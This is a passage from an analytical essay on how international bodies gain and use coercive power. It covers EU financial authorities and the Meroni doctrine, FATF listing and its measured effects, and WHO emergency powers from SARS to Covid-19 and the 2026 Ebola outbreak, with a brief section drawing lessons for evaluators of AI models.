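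4. If a supervisor does not obey in time, the authority may give the order directly to a bank or other firm, for example to stop a certain practice. The supervisor must have clearly failed to apply the law, the matter must be urgent, and the rule in question must bind the firm directly.
5. A government that thinks an order to its supervisor interferes with its public finances can suspend it by objecting within three working days. The Council then has ten working days to decide whether to revoke the order.

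During the founding negotiations, governments narrowed this power before they agreed to it. In June 2009, at Britain's insistence, they agreed that the authorities' decisions must not affect national budgets. The Commission's draft that September would have let the Commission itself declare an emergency, but the governments gave that decision to the Council. The final text can therefore be compared with a stronger draft, which was not possible in the case of the Basel Committee. So even after the worst financial crisis in decades, governments found it easier to agree on a power they could keep under their own control.

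The Council appears never to have declared such an emergency. It did not do so in the euro crisis, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic or after the bank failures of 2023. A declaration could frighten investors, and it would not provide money, which a failing bank usually needs most.

ESMA has used narrower powers that need no emergency declaration. In March 2020, as share prices fell, it issued a binding order that investors report short positions of at least 0.1 percent of a company's shares to national regulators, down from the usual 0.2 percent. National regulators in six countries, including France and Italy, went further and banned new short positions for about two months.

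### The Meroni doctrine and the short-selling case

EU law also limits how much power governments can give such a body. The limit dates from 1958, when the Court of Justice ruled in favour of Meroni, an Italian steel company that had challenged its bill for a levy on steelmakers. The levy subsidised imported scrap metal, and the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run the scheme.

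The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if courts can review their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make economic policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the institution that the treaty made responsible. This rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, helps to explain why the Council has to declare an emergency and why the Commission has to adopt the authorities' technical standards. It does not restrict the EU's AI Office in the same way, because the office is part of the Commission.

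The doctrine was tested again after a 2012 regulation let ESMA restrict or ban short selling throughout the EU. The British government asked the Court to annul this power, mainly arguing that ESMA would have to make difficult judgments about whether a threat existed and how to respond, which was the discretion that Meroni ruled out. It also argued that the treaties provided no legal basis for giving an agency this power. One of the Court's advocates general, who advise the judges, agreed with Britain on the legal basis.

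The Court rejected the challenge in January 2014, in case C-270/12. Unlike the bodies in Meroni, ESMA was a public body that the EU's legislators had created. It could act only if there was a threat to the markets or to financial stability with effects across borders, and if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board and consider whether a measure would work and do disproportionate harm, and its measures were temporary. The Court concluded that these conditions limited ESMA's discretion enough for judges to review its decisions.

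In practice, the judgment fairly clearly allows an EU agency to have coercive powers, including over private firms, if the law sets out in detail when and how it may use them. Legislators have to write these conditions beforehand, which makes it harder to prepare for a new kind of crisis. Critics of the judgment also doubt that a phrase like "threat to financial stability" is much of a limit.

### Head start or delay

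The early committees and the voluntary code made the new powers easier to set up. The Commission took many of the regulation's provisions from the code and expected this to limit rating agencies' costs, since many of them already complied with the code. Agencies applied to register through CESR, which also had to build a public database of how often borrowers with each rating defaulted. ESMA took over CESR's staff contracts and unfinished work. The three authorities opened less than two years after the de Larosière report, which would have been difficult without existing organisations to build on.

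The committees also passed on their methods to the authorities that replaced them. In 2010 the banking committee tested whether 91 banks could survive a recession, and only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The committee's successor, the EBA, ran a similar test in 2011, and the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed it shortly before collapsing. That December the EBA told large banks to raise their main capital ratio to 9 percent by the following June. This was only a recommendation, but most complied because their governments had already agreed to the target and national supervisors could enforce it.

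There is also good evidence that the voluntary approach delayed legislation. CESR advised against a law in 2005, and the Commission cited the code when it declined to propose one in 2006. The weak code made a stronger law look unnecessary, an effect that is usually hard to document. But the delay probably did little to cause the losses. The worst ratings dated from 2005 to 2007, and a proposal made in early 2006 is unlikely to have become law in time to prevent many of them. With an earlier law, European supervisors could at least have investigated the agencies during the crisis, as the SEC did.

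The authorities kept some of the committees' practices. The voting members of each authority's main board are still mostly the heads of the national supervisors, who have to judge one another. In 2019 EBA staff investigated how the Danish and Estonian supervisors had dealt with Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion of payments, many of them suspicious. The board voted down a draft recommendation that would have found that both supervisors had broken EU law. The EU has since founded a separate anti-money-laundering authority, in which a small board of full-time members takes most decisions about individual firms.

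## The Financial Action Task Force: coercion through lists

The money-laundering rules that applied to Danske Bank's Estonian branch come largely from the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). No treaty created the FATF, and it cannot fine a bank or order a government to act. Yet governments rewrite their criminal law to stay off its lists, which makes the FATF the strongest counterexample to the claim that a body set up without enforcement powers will find it harder to coerce later.

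### A founding without lists

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989, mainly to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. The other founding members were the European Commission and eight smaller rich countries, such as Australia, Spain and Switzerland. In April 1990 the FATF published forty recommendations for countries, which included making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and helping one another's investigators. The FATF now has about forty members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through nine regional bodies.

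According to archival records, the Task Force's early members discussed blacklists but rejected them in favour of peer review and studies of how criminals move money. This is some evidence that leaving out the lists made agreement easier, but it doesn't prove that any country would have stayed out of a tougher body.

In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, among them Russia, Israel and the Philippines. None of the 15 was a member, and members can agree more easily to penalise outsiders than themselves. The FATF added eight more names in 2001 and then stopped, partly because the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to which most of the listed countries belonged, disliked the process. After the financial crisis the G20's leaders asked for a new public list, and the present system started in February 2010. It also covers members, and Iceland, Turkey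 and South Africa have spent time on its grey list.

### From evaluation to countermeasures

A country goes through up to six stages.

1. **Mutual evaluation.** Roughly once a decade, a team of experts, many of them officials from other countries, compares the country's laws with the recommendations. The team then visits to see whether the laws work in practice.
2. **Ratings.** The team rates compliance with each recommendation on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". It also rates effectiveness on eleven outcomes, from "high" to "low", which goes further than the Basel Committee's grades for written rules. The country can dispute the draft before the members approve and publish it.
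3. **Referral.** Poor ratings send the country to a review group. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, for example, low effectiveness on six of the eleven outcomes was enough. Refusing to take part in the process is also a ground for referral.
4. **Observation period.** The country normally has a year to correct the main problems.
5. **Grey list.** If it has not done enough, its government makes a public commitment to an action plan with deadlines. The FATF names the country as a "jurisdiction under increased monitoring" and reviews its progress at meetings held three times a year.
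6. **Black list.** For countries with serious failings that do not cooperate, the FATF calls on governments to require extra checks on customers and payments. In the worst cases it calls for countermeasures, such as closing branches of the country's banks.

Listing a country takes a long time. Kuwait's evaluation report dates from June 2024 and Papua New Guinea's from September 2024, but both joined the grey list only in February 2026. Getting off the list takes even longer. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), Côte d'Ivoire entered the list in October 2024. In June 2026 the FATF judged its plan substantially complete, which allowed inspectors to visit, and in October it removed the country. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines.

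The FATF's most recent meeting took place in Paris on 28–30 October 2026. *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, reports that the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list. It added no new jurisdictions, so 18 of the 22 in the June edition of the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) remain.

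| List | Countries and territories after the October 2026 meeting |
|---|---|
| Black, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |
| Black, with extra checks only | Myanmar |
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |

National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that Myanmar could face countermeasures and Vietnam could face unspecified "next steps" if they have not made progress by February 2027.

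### Banks, correspondent accounts and national law

A bank in Nairobi that wants to pay a supplier in Texas needs dollars, which it usually gets through a correspondent account, an account at a larger bank in the United States. Suppose the account earns the American bank $100,000 a year in fees, but Kenya's listing leads the bank to make extra checks that cost $150,000. The American bank will probably close the account, even if it suspects nobody of a crime. This is known as de-risking. The Kenyan bank must then find another correspondent or stop making such payments.

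American banks have good reason to be careful. In 2012 HSBC paid US authorities $1.9 billion, partly because Mexican drug cartels had moved money through its American subsidiary.

The FATF doesn't ask for any of this in the case of grey-listed countries. In the February 2026 edition of its statement, FATF does not call for extra checks on them, and says its standards "do not envisage de-risking". It asks only that governments take its findings into account when they assess risks. How much force this has depends on national law:

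- The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries outside the EU, which largely follows the FATF's. EU law requires banks to make extra checks on business with these countries, including the grey-listed ones.
- In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) tells banks about changes to the lists and reminds them that the law requires suitable controls on correspondent accounts. Fullerton Observer's *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions with Anti-Money Laundering* (2023) reprints one such notice.
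- India's central bank also passes the lists on, but it adds that they do not rule out legitimate trade, according to Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026).

The grey list works mostly through pressure rather than coercion, because no authority orders banks to close unprofitable accounts. But banks apply this pressure partly because they fear penalties under national law. Countermeasures are fully coercive, but governments impose them, not the FATF.

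### How much listing costs a country

The political scientist Julia Morse has made the best-known case that the lists work. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. She calls this mechanism market enforcement. To test the effect on banking, she used quarterly data for 2010–2015 to compare each country's cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of its links with foreign banks, when it was on a list and when it was not. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in these liabilities.

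Researchers who later repeated the banking analysis found that missing data had reduced the sample from 47 listed countries to 10. Removing the control variables, such as inflation and public debt, barely changed the result for those ten and allowed the researchers to include all 47 countries, plus 88 that had never been listed. With the larger sample, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant drop in portfolio investment from abroad, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

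Their explanation is that banks already have better information. A bank may consult dozens of official lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so one more warning about a whole country adds little. On this view, governments change their laws because they believe, without support from the data, that listing is expensive, and the FATF benefits from that belief.

Two working papers suggest the opposite. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF study, used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, with an algorithm choosing the control variables from a long list of candidates. It estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. This is a very large effect, since foreign direct investment in a typical developing country is only a few percent of GDP.

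In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) arrived at a much smaller figure. They used a similar technique and also looked for a sudden change around the day the FATF publishes its decision. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. The fall occurred mainly in emerging and developing countries and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital. When a country left the list, only 40–70 percent of the lost inflows came back, possibly because banks that have closed a correspondent account are slow to open a new one.

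Lagarda and Verastegui also cite research on payment messages between banks, in which grey-listed countries received 7–10 percent fewer payments, while the number they sent showed no consistent change.

### Why the estimates disagree

The FATF lists countries with weak controls. These countries often also have corruption, conflict and bad government, which deter investors whether or not a country is listed. A simple comparison between listed and unlisted countries therefore overstates the harm listing does.

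Comparing the same country before and after listing avoids some of this, but it can understate the harm listing does. The evaluation report comes out more than a year before the decision, so foreign banks have time to react early. Lagarda and Verastegui deal with this by measuring only what changes when the FATF publishes the list. Their figures leave out whatever banks did earlier, which is one reason the figures are lower than the IMF paper's.

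The countries that most fear being listed may reform during the observation period and so never appear in the data as listed. Listed countries are more likely to be those that could not reform in time or had less to lose. None of these studies can therefore measure the full effect of the threat of listing.

The lists' effect on laws is easier to believe than any particular estimate of the financial damage they cause. Governments have hired consultants to prepare for evaluations, and business groups in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform because they feared the lists. That fear can change laws even if listing turns out to do little financial damage.

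### The change of agenda after September 2001

The FATF had no recommendations on terrorist financing before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It adopted eight at a special meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October. *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism* (Zagaris, 2004) describes how the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing then became a single regime.

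Seven weeks is fast for an international standard-setter, but the United States and the UN Security Council imposed binding measures sooner. President George W. Bush ordered a freeze on terrorists' assets on 23 September. Five days later the Security Council required all countries to do the same and to make terrorist financing a crime. In October, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from correspondent accounts.

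The FATF's lack of legal powers did not delay any of this. It contributed later by evaluating whether countries had passed the laws and listing some that had not. The Security Council's resolution was binding, but the UN had no comparable system of public ratings, so the FATF's evaluations and lists made the resolution harder to ignore.

### Iran and North Korea

The two countries under countermeasures have responded least. In 2016 Iran agreed to an action plan, and the FATF suspended its call for countermeasures. The FATF renewed the call in February 2020 because Iran had not adopted two UN conventions, on organised crime and on terrorist financing. Iran has since moved to ratify them, but with reservations that the FATF considers too broad. According to FIN-FSA, Iran has still not dealt with most of its plan ten years later. American sanctions had already cut the country off from most international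 banking, so the FATF had little left to threaten it with.

North Korea had the same experience before the FATF called for countermeasures against it in 2011. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for the North Korean government and proposed to bar it from correspondent accounts. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and banks elsewhere stopped dealing with the country. The United States achieved this through its control over access to dollars, without any FATF listing. Countermeasures have not isolated North Korea either, and the FATF noted in October 2026 that the country's links with the international financial system had increased.

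### Russia, suspended but not listed

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 countries and the EU froze some $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days. The FATF moved far more slowly. It limited Russia's role in June 2022 and suspended its membership in February 2023, on the ground that the war violated the FATF's principles. AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures* reports that the suspension was still in force in February 2026. Ukraine repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on the black list, but the FATF has never put Russia on either list.

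Two factors probably kept Russia off the lists. The FATF decides by consensus, and members such as China and India, which went on trading with Russia, had little reason to isolate it. The procedure also made listing difficult, because Russia's 2019 evaluation report was fairly good and the lists are supposed to reflect a country's controls on dirty money, not its foreign policy. Listing Russia for the invasion would have made it easier for other governments to dismiss the lists as political. However, the 2019 rating is a poor guide to a government that has since organised large-scale evasion of sanctions.

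Western governments sanctioned Russia under their own laws, without an FATF listing. A listing might have made banks in neutral countries more careful with Russian customers. The United States pursued that aim directly in December 2023 by threatening to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 FinCEN barred American financial institutions from transfers to or from MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange in the Seychelles, because of alleged laundering for Russians. The Seychelles was not on either FATF list.

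Russia's case still shows a limit of the lists. They work against countries with few supporters among the members, but a large member with useful trading partners can expect protection.

### Criticisms and replies

The lists fall mostly on poorer countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) counted only three places from the Global North on them, and two of those, Bulgaria and Monaco, have since left. Rich countries have serious gaps too. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on disclosing who owns a company, but its other ratings kept it off the list. The FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December.

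The FATF's defenders can answer that poor countries do have weaker controls. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated "low", according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* (2026). That rate could equally mean that the standards are too demanding for governments with few trained investigators. The FATF has partly accepted this. Since 2024 it has normally kept the least developed countries out of its review group unless it sees a significant risk, and it gives those it does review two years to improve instead of one. At the October meeting it also agreed on tailored assessments for countries with little capacity.

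A second complaint is that countries comply only on paper. Ninety-six percent of states have largely met the requirement to make money laundering a crime, but many seldom prosecute anyone. When researchers wrote to banks as invented customers whose stories should have aroused suspicion, many banks offered their services, and banks in the leading financial centres were among the worst. The FATF has responded by giving more weight to effectiveness in its current round of evaluations. Researchers still do not know whether listing reduces crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not address this question.

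Governments have also used the recommendations as an excuse to act against their critics. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) quotes Aakar Patel, chair of Amnesty International India, who accuses the Indian government of using them to tighten laws that officials "routinely misused to target and silence critics". In 2023 the FATF rewrote its recommendation on charities to say that controls should be proportionate and not disrupt legitimate work. The next year its evaluators found India only partially compliant with it. But a poor rating on a single recommendation has no automatic consequences, and the FATF cannot order a government to unfreeze a charity's account or a bank to keep a poor country's business. Without legal powers, it can prompt governments and banks to act but has little control over whom they act against.

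### What an AI evaluator would need

The FATF relies on a chokepoint that others control, because access to the main currencies runs through a limited number of large banks. It publishes its judgments, so any bank or government can act on them. Its most powerful members have laws against dirty money and are willing to use them, at least against some countries.

An evaluator of AI models would also need a chokepoint. Frontier AI developers depend on advanced chips, data centres, and corporate and government customers. Whoever controls access to any of these could penalise a developer for poor evaluation results, even if the evaluator itself had no power over the developer. Some proposals call for certifying countries instead of models, which is closer to what the FATF does.

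Public grades matter less if a single government controls the chokepoint and is ready to use it, because a confidential report to that government would be enough. An evaluator that hoped for pressure from cloud companies, insurers or customers would have to publish its results. It could then also treat a developer's refusal to be evaluated as a bad result, as the FATF does with governments. But it would need a faster timetable than the FATF's, which gives a country well over a year between its evaluation and a listing. In that time, a developer may replace its model several times.

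Governments' willingness to act would be the hardest condition to meet. The United States loses very little when it cuts off a bank in Macau or an exchange in the Seychelles, but a government that acts on an unfavorable AI evaluation may have to restrain one of its own most valuable companies.

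## The World Health Organization and the Covid-19 emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a United Nations agency to which almost every country belongs. In the spring of 2003 it published the names of cities and provinces that travellers should avoid because of a new disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The WHO could not stop anyone from going there, but those places lost visitors and trade because of its warnings.

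### SARS in 2003

The first SARS patients fell ill in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. China told the WHO almost nothing until February, shortly before an infected doctor carried the disease to a Hong Kong hotel, whose guests took it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. International rules then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report SARS. The rules also gave the WHO no clear authority to warn travellers about it.

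The WHO issued a global alert about SARS on 12 March 2003. On 2 April it advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and three weeks later it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew the Toronto warning within a week. The director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China for not letting foreign experts help sooner. Later in April the Chinese government dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing and began to report cases more openly.

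Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) call the WHO's conduct during the SARS outbreak an unprecedented self-assertion of executive powers. The outbreak ended in July after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths, which made the WHO's assertiveness look justified. But governments imposed the quarantines under their own laws, and SARS was easier to contain than many diseases because people spread it mainly when they were visibly ill.

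### What the 2005 Regulations added and left out

The WHO's members asked for new rules in 1995, but the work went slowly until the SARS outbreak, which Jansen (2021), in *Decisionmaking of the WHO During COVID-19 Pandemic*, credits with creating important momentum. The members adopted the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) in May 2005, and the Regulations took effect in June 2007. Unlike the Basel standards, they are binding law for every member that does not opt out in time, but the WHO has no power to enforce them.

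| Subject | What the Regulations provide | What the WHO can do if a state resists |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A state must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it | Use other sources, such as news reports, and ask the state to verify them |
| Verification | The state must give a first reply within 24 hours | Offer help and, if the state refuses it and the risk is great enough, tell other governments what it knows |
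| Visits | A state has no duty to let the WHO's experts in | Ask again |
| Declaring an emergency | The director-general decides, after hearing the state and a committee of outside experts | Declare it anyway, since the state has no veto |
| Temporary recommendations | The director-general issues non-binding advice, which lapses after three months unless renewed | Repeat the advice |
| Additional measures by states | Article 43 lets states go further than the advice, under certain conditions | Ask the state to reconsider |

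The official term for the declared emergency is a "public health emergency of international concern". An event may qualify, and so require notification, if it meets at least two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

Article 43 is a compromise between national sovereignty and open borders. A government may protect its people more strictly than the WHO advises, but it must have scientific grounds and must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If it refuses entry to travellers or holds them for more than a day, it must inform the WHO within 48 hours and explain why. *Clarifying IHR Article 43* (2020), by a group of legal scholars, explains how to interpret these conditions. But no court automatically hears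 disputes about them, and a government that ignores them faces no penalty. The WHO has said that peer pressure and public knowledge are the best incentives to comply.

### From the first reports to the declaration of a pandemic

The fullest account of how the WHO used these rules in early 2020 is *COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The WHO's members had requested the panel, a group of outside experts led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia.

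The WHO heard of the outbreak in Wuhan from three sources on 31 December 2019, none of them a formal notification from China. Health officials in Taiwan had seen press reports and asked about them, a disease-tracking website had posted a translated article, and the WHO's office in China had noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. Chinese officials replied that day with details of 44 cases. On 5 January the WHO alerted all governments.

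The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. China agreed on 15 January to let the WHO visit Wuhan, which it did on 20 and 21 January. On the first day of the visit, Chinese experts said on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January.

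The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was split, with several members thinking it too early to declare an emergency, according to its statement. The committee also asked for an intermediate level of alert, because the Regulations provided for nothing short of an emergency. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, could have declared an emergency anyway, but he waited until the committee met again and recommended it. He declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Based on the information it had, the committee did not recommend any restrictions on travel or trade.

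Many governments did little in February. On 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning under the Regulations, and he used it partly out of alarm at how little governments were doing.

### Information that nobody could compel

Nobody had the legal power to make China share the genome or open Wuhan's hospitals to foreign experts, so other governments depended on its consent as much as the WHO did. An Associated Press investigation, described by Medical Xpress (2021), found that WHO officials repeatedly praised China in public while complaining in private that it was holding back important information, including the genome. One would expect this of a body whose access depends on goodwill.

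With a right of entry, experts might have reached Wuhan's hospitals up to two weeks earlier. They could have asked whether doctors and nurses were falling ill, which would have been strong evidence that the virus spread between people. But the WHO has no means of enforcing such a right, and a government that must admit visitors can still choose whom they meet and which records they see. China answered the WHO's formal request within the 24-hour deadline but left out much of what other countries needed.

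The WHO also failed to use some of the freedom it had. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. It also thought the WHO could have told governments to assume the virus was spreading between people, as respiratory viruses usually do, instead of waiting for proof. The panel partly blamed the Regulations, which it said "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". The Regulations have elaborate rules on confidentiality and verification, and focus more on what governments should not do than on what they should.

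An earlier declaration might not have changed much, since so many governments waited weeks to act after the actual one. The lack of access has had a longer effect on research into the virus's origin. In June 2025 a WHO expert advisory group reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and about safety in the city's laboratories.

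### Travel bans that the WHO could not prevent

At the borders the WHO had the opposite problem, because it wanted governments to use less coercion. On 31 January 2020, the day after the committee advised against travel restrictions, President Trump used a 1952 immigration law to bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Australia announced a similar ban the next day. By 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO of measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, and by late April all 217 destinations tracked by the UN's tourism agency had travel restrictions.

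Governments had ignored such advice before. In 2009, when the WHO declared swine flu the first emergency under the new Regulations, several countries suspended flights to Mexico and others banned pork imports, although the WHO had advised against both. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* says several members did not follow the recommendations.

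A more careful count exists for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, during which the WHO advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015 and wrote to embassies where the information was missing or contradictory. They found usable information for 187 countries.

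| Policy towards foreigners arriving from countries with widespread Ebola | Countries |
|---|---|
| No entry | 43 |
| Entry only with a medical certificate | 8 |
| Compulsory quarantine | 6 |
| Entry refused only to citizens of the affected countries | 1 |
| No ban or other substantial restriction | 129 |

Bans were common in Africa and the Americas, but only one country in the WHO's European region had one. Canada and Australia also had bans, so wealth and expertise did not guarantee compliance. Some measures also made little medical sense. A certificate did not show that a traveller was free of Ebola, because symptoms can take three weeks to appear and a test can miss the disease until the third day of symptoms.

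The study describes policies at only one time, late in the Ebola epidemic, and its main source for about a quarter of the countries was a travel or news website. Stricter policies were also not necessarily illegal, because Article 43 allows some of them. Still, the figures limit the claim in *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014), made during the epidemic, that the WHO's emergency decisions are authoritative in practice even though it can only make recommendations. About two thirds of governments stayed within the advice on Ebola, but almost none did in 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading nearly everywhere.

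It is hard to say whether the WHO's advice delayed useful restrictions. Some governments may have kept their borders open longer because of it. But any government with suitable laws could ignore the advice at once, and several did. Early closures helped countries such as New Zealand and Australia, which could control nearly all arrivals. The American ban on travellers from China did much less, partly because it left out Europe, the source of most early infections in New York. If the WHO had had the power to forbid travel bans, it might have prevented some that worked.

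The two failures are connected, because a government that expects other countries to close their borders has a reason to conceal an outbreak. If the WHO could prevent unjustified bans, governments would risk less by reporting early, and the WHO would have less need to force information out of them.

### What the Panel wanted and what governments accepted

In May 2021 the Independent Panel recommended new powers to deal with the first failure. The Brussels Times' *How to reinforce WHO and make COVID-19 the last pandemic* quotes its proposal that the WHO should be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. The panel also wanted the WHO to get samples and short-notice access to relevant sites. To protect the director-general from political pressure, it proposed a single seven-year term instead of the present five-year term, which members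 can renew once.

PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* expressed doubt that governments would accept investigations without their consent, and stated that the WHO could not publish information about an outbreak without the country's approval. The second claim is a little too strong, because the Regulations let the WHO share information in certain cases, for example once it has declared an emergency.

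Governments then proposed more than 300 amendments to the Regulations. The WHO's *Reference document* (2023) lists them beside an expert committee's comments. One proposal would delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations. Another would have governments promise to follow those recommendations during an emergency. A third would let the WHO recommend that a country withdraw an excessive travel restriction. The country would have two weeks to comply, and if the country objected, the emergency committee would make the final decision.

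None of these became law. The members adopted a weaker package by consensus in June 2024, and the amended text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), still defines recommendations as non-binding advice. It contains no right of entry or sanctions. It adds a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and a new committee of member states is meant to help countries comply, without punishing them.

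This is better evidence than the WHO's earlier history that leaving out enforcement makes agreement easier, because governments agreed only after dropping stronger drafts. The weaker text took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States and Italy had rejected it that July. American officials said it would let the WHO order lockdowns, which it does not. The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, as Rebel News, a right-wing Canadian outlet that opposes the WHO's plans, notes in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

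### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

In May 2025 the WHO's members also adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. The vote in committee was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. The treaty covers prevention, research and the supply of medicines. It expressly denies the WHO any authority to order countries to ban or admit travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns, so the WHO cannot use it to make a country change border rules that are too strict or too lax.

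The negotiators postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to up to 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, including at least 10 percent of production as a donation. Legally binding contracts would secure these supplies.

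Governments disagree about who has to commit to what. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Nobody could then tell which company had used which sequence, so developing countries would have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting products. The September talks also left open which pathogens the system should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy group, reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

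The annex to the Pandemic Agreement was due in May 2026, but the members extended the deadline by a year. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March 2027. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, so it is not yet in force anywhere.

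Fearon's model predicts this delay. Governments quickly agreed that the WHO should have no authority over lockdowns, but they are still negotiating contracts that companies and countries expect to be bound by. But the annex also involves a conflict over money and vaccines, and would probably be difficult to agree on under any system of enforcement.

### Ebola in 2026

An Ebola epidemic that broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and reached Uganda was an early test of the amended Regulations. No approved vaccine exists for the strain, Bundibugyo. According to allAfrica's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026), Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May, after consulting the affected states, but decided that it was not a pandemic emergency. He acted two days after the Congolese authorities had declared the outbreak and two days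 before the emergency committee first met. That was much faster than in 2020, but the declaration still came late in the epidemic. HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026) reported 336 suspected cases in Congo by then.

Little had changed at the borders. MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* lists entry bans by the United States, Canada, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain. The American ban included permanent residents who had recently been in the region. Uganda closed its border with Congo for four weeks, except to cargo and emergency teams. *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (Tasamba, 2026) reports that on 30 May Tedros urged governments to reconsider and warned that restrictions could discourage countries from reporting cases openly.

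### Whether crises strengthen the WHO

*International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), by the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, describes how international organisations, including the WHO, have stretched the limits of their competence during crises. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, his E-International Relations summary of a book on the subject, he writes that members sometimes make these emergency powers permanent, which he calls a ratchet, and sometimes take them back or restrict them, which he calls a rollback.

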